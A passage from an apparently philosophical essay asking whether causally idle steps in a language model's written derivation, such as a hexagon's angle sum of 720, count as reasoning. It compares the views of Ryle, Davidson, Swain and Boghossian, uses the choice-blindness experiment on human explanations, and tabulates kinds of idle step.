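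Ryle gives stronger support for counting idle steps as reasoning. He compares building a theory to making a path, and stating the theory to walking along the path afterwards. In his example, a detective reasons that the poacher could not have killed the squire, so the gamekeeper did. The detective later repeats this to a superior and again in court. Ryle says the detective is drawing his conclusion each time, not only the first time. By this standard, a model that already has its answer can still draw it as a conclusion when it writes out the derivation.

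Ryle requires the speaker to have mastered the argument, and he compares this mastery to a skill. Someone who recites sentences without attending to their meaning is only parroting them. The evidence that a model has mastered an argument would be what else it can do with it. If it can find the angle sum of a polygon with 37 sides and answer an objection to the use of triangles, then its derivation for the hexagon applies an argument it has mastered. It is only reciting if all it can do is repeat the lines about hexagons. Neither result shows whether the derivation caused the model to answer 720.

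Davidson replied to the non-causal view in 1963. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for ending the earlier consensus and making the causal view dominant. In a passage quoted in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004), he pointed out that someone may do what they had a reason to do without having done it for that reason. Suppose a woman telephones her brother on his birthday. She has a reason to wish him well, but she calls because she needs a loan. Both reasons support calling, but only one is why she called. An account that leaves out causes has to explain this "because" in some other way.

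As Speaks notes, Davidson's case rests largely on the lack of a good alternative. Davidson also knew that deviant causal chains were a problem for actions as well as beliefs. Non-causal theorists can reply that a reason explains an action by placing the action in a wider pattern, but the birthday and the loan may fit the pattern of the woman's life equally well. Davidson's point also applies to the hexagon, where recall and the derivation both lead to 720. The non-causal view explains how an idle derivation can justify the answer to a reader, but not how the derivation could be the model's reason for giving that answer.

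### The comparison with people

People's stated reasons are often causally idle too, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. A defender of language models may ask that models be judged by the same standard. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment that isolates idle reasons unusually well. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

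Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some named features that only the rejected face had. One participant mentioned liking earrings, but these could not have been the reason for the choice because the woman first chosen wore none. The explanations given after a swap were about as emotional, specific and confident as those given when no swap occurred.

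The experiment is a reason not to infer from a model's idle steps that it never reasons, since a thinker can give idle reasons on some occasions and reason well on others. It also shows that a fluent, specific explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice, whether a person or a model gives it.

But the experiment does not support counting idle reasons as reasoning. Nobody would say that the participant chose the first face because of earrings. Treating people and machines equally therefore means applying the causal condition to people as well. Nor does the experiment show that people's reasons are generally idle. It concerned explanations people gave after quick judgements of taste, whereas a model writes its steps before its answer. A closer comparison would be someone doing long division on paper, where changing a digit partway through would often change the result.

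Boghossian would reject the comparison for a different reason. He reserves inference, in the sense that matters to epistemology, for processes a thinker can be responsible for. He excludes machines because we hold their designers or users responsible instead. His criterion would exclude both the steps that determine a model's answer and the idle ones, so it does not help to decide what idleness implies.

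### Kinds of idle step

The table shows whether a model could count as having reasoned from an idle step to its answer under each theory. The entries for doxastic theories assume that the model can have beliefs and that it takes the step to support its answer, unless the step is filler or leads to a different answer. The entries for Ryle's theory assume that the model has mastered the argument.

| Idle step | Causal theories | Swain | Doxastic theories | Ryle |
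|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation that would have produced the answer if recall had failed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Derivation that the model would have ignored even then | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check that would have caught an error | No, but it protects the answer | Only if it could have supplied the answer | Yes | Yes, if it sets out an argument for the answer |
| Empty check, such as "That looks right" | No | No | Yes | No |
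| Accurate record of an internal inference | No, but the model reasoned internally | Only if it could have replaced that inference | Yes | Yes |
| Inference to a conclusion that the answer does not use | No, but the model reasoned to that conclusion | No | No | No |
| Filler or an irrelevant remark | No | No | No | No |

Causal theories give the most defensible verdicts, provided that the qualifications are kept. Swain's theory counts text that a model derived from its answer as a reason for that answer. Doxastic theories allow even an empty check to be a basis for the answer if the model takes it as support. Ryle's view concerns whether the model can use an argument, and a model may be able to use an argument that played no part in producing its answer.

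The text of a step does not show where the step belongs in the table. The line "4 × 180 = 720" would look the same whether it was a derivation in reserve, a derivation that the model would have ignored, part of a working check or the record of an internal calculation.
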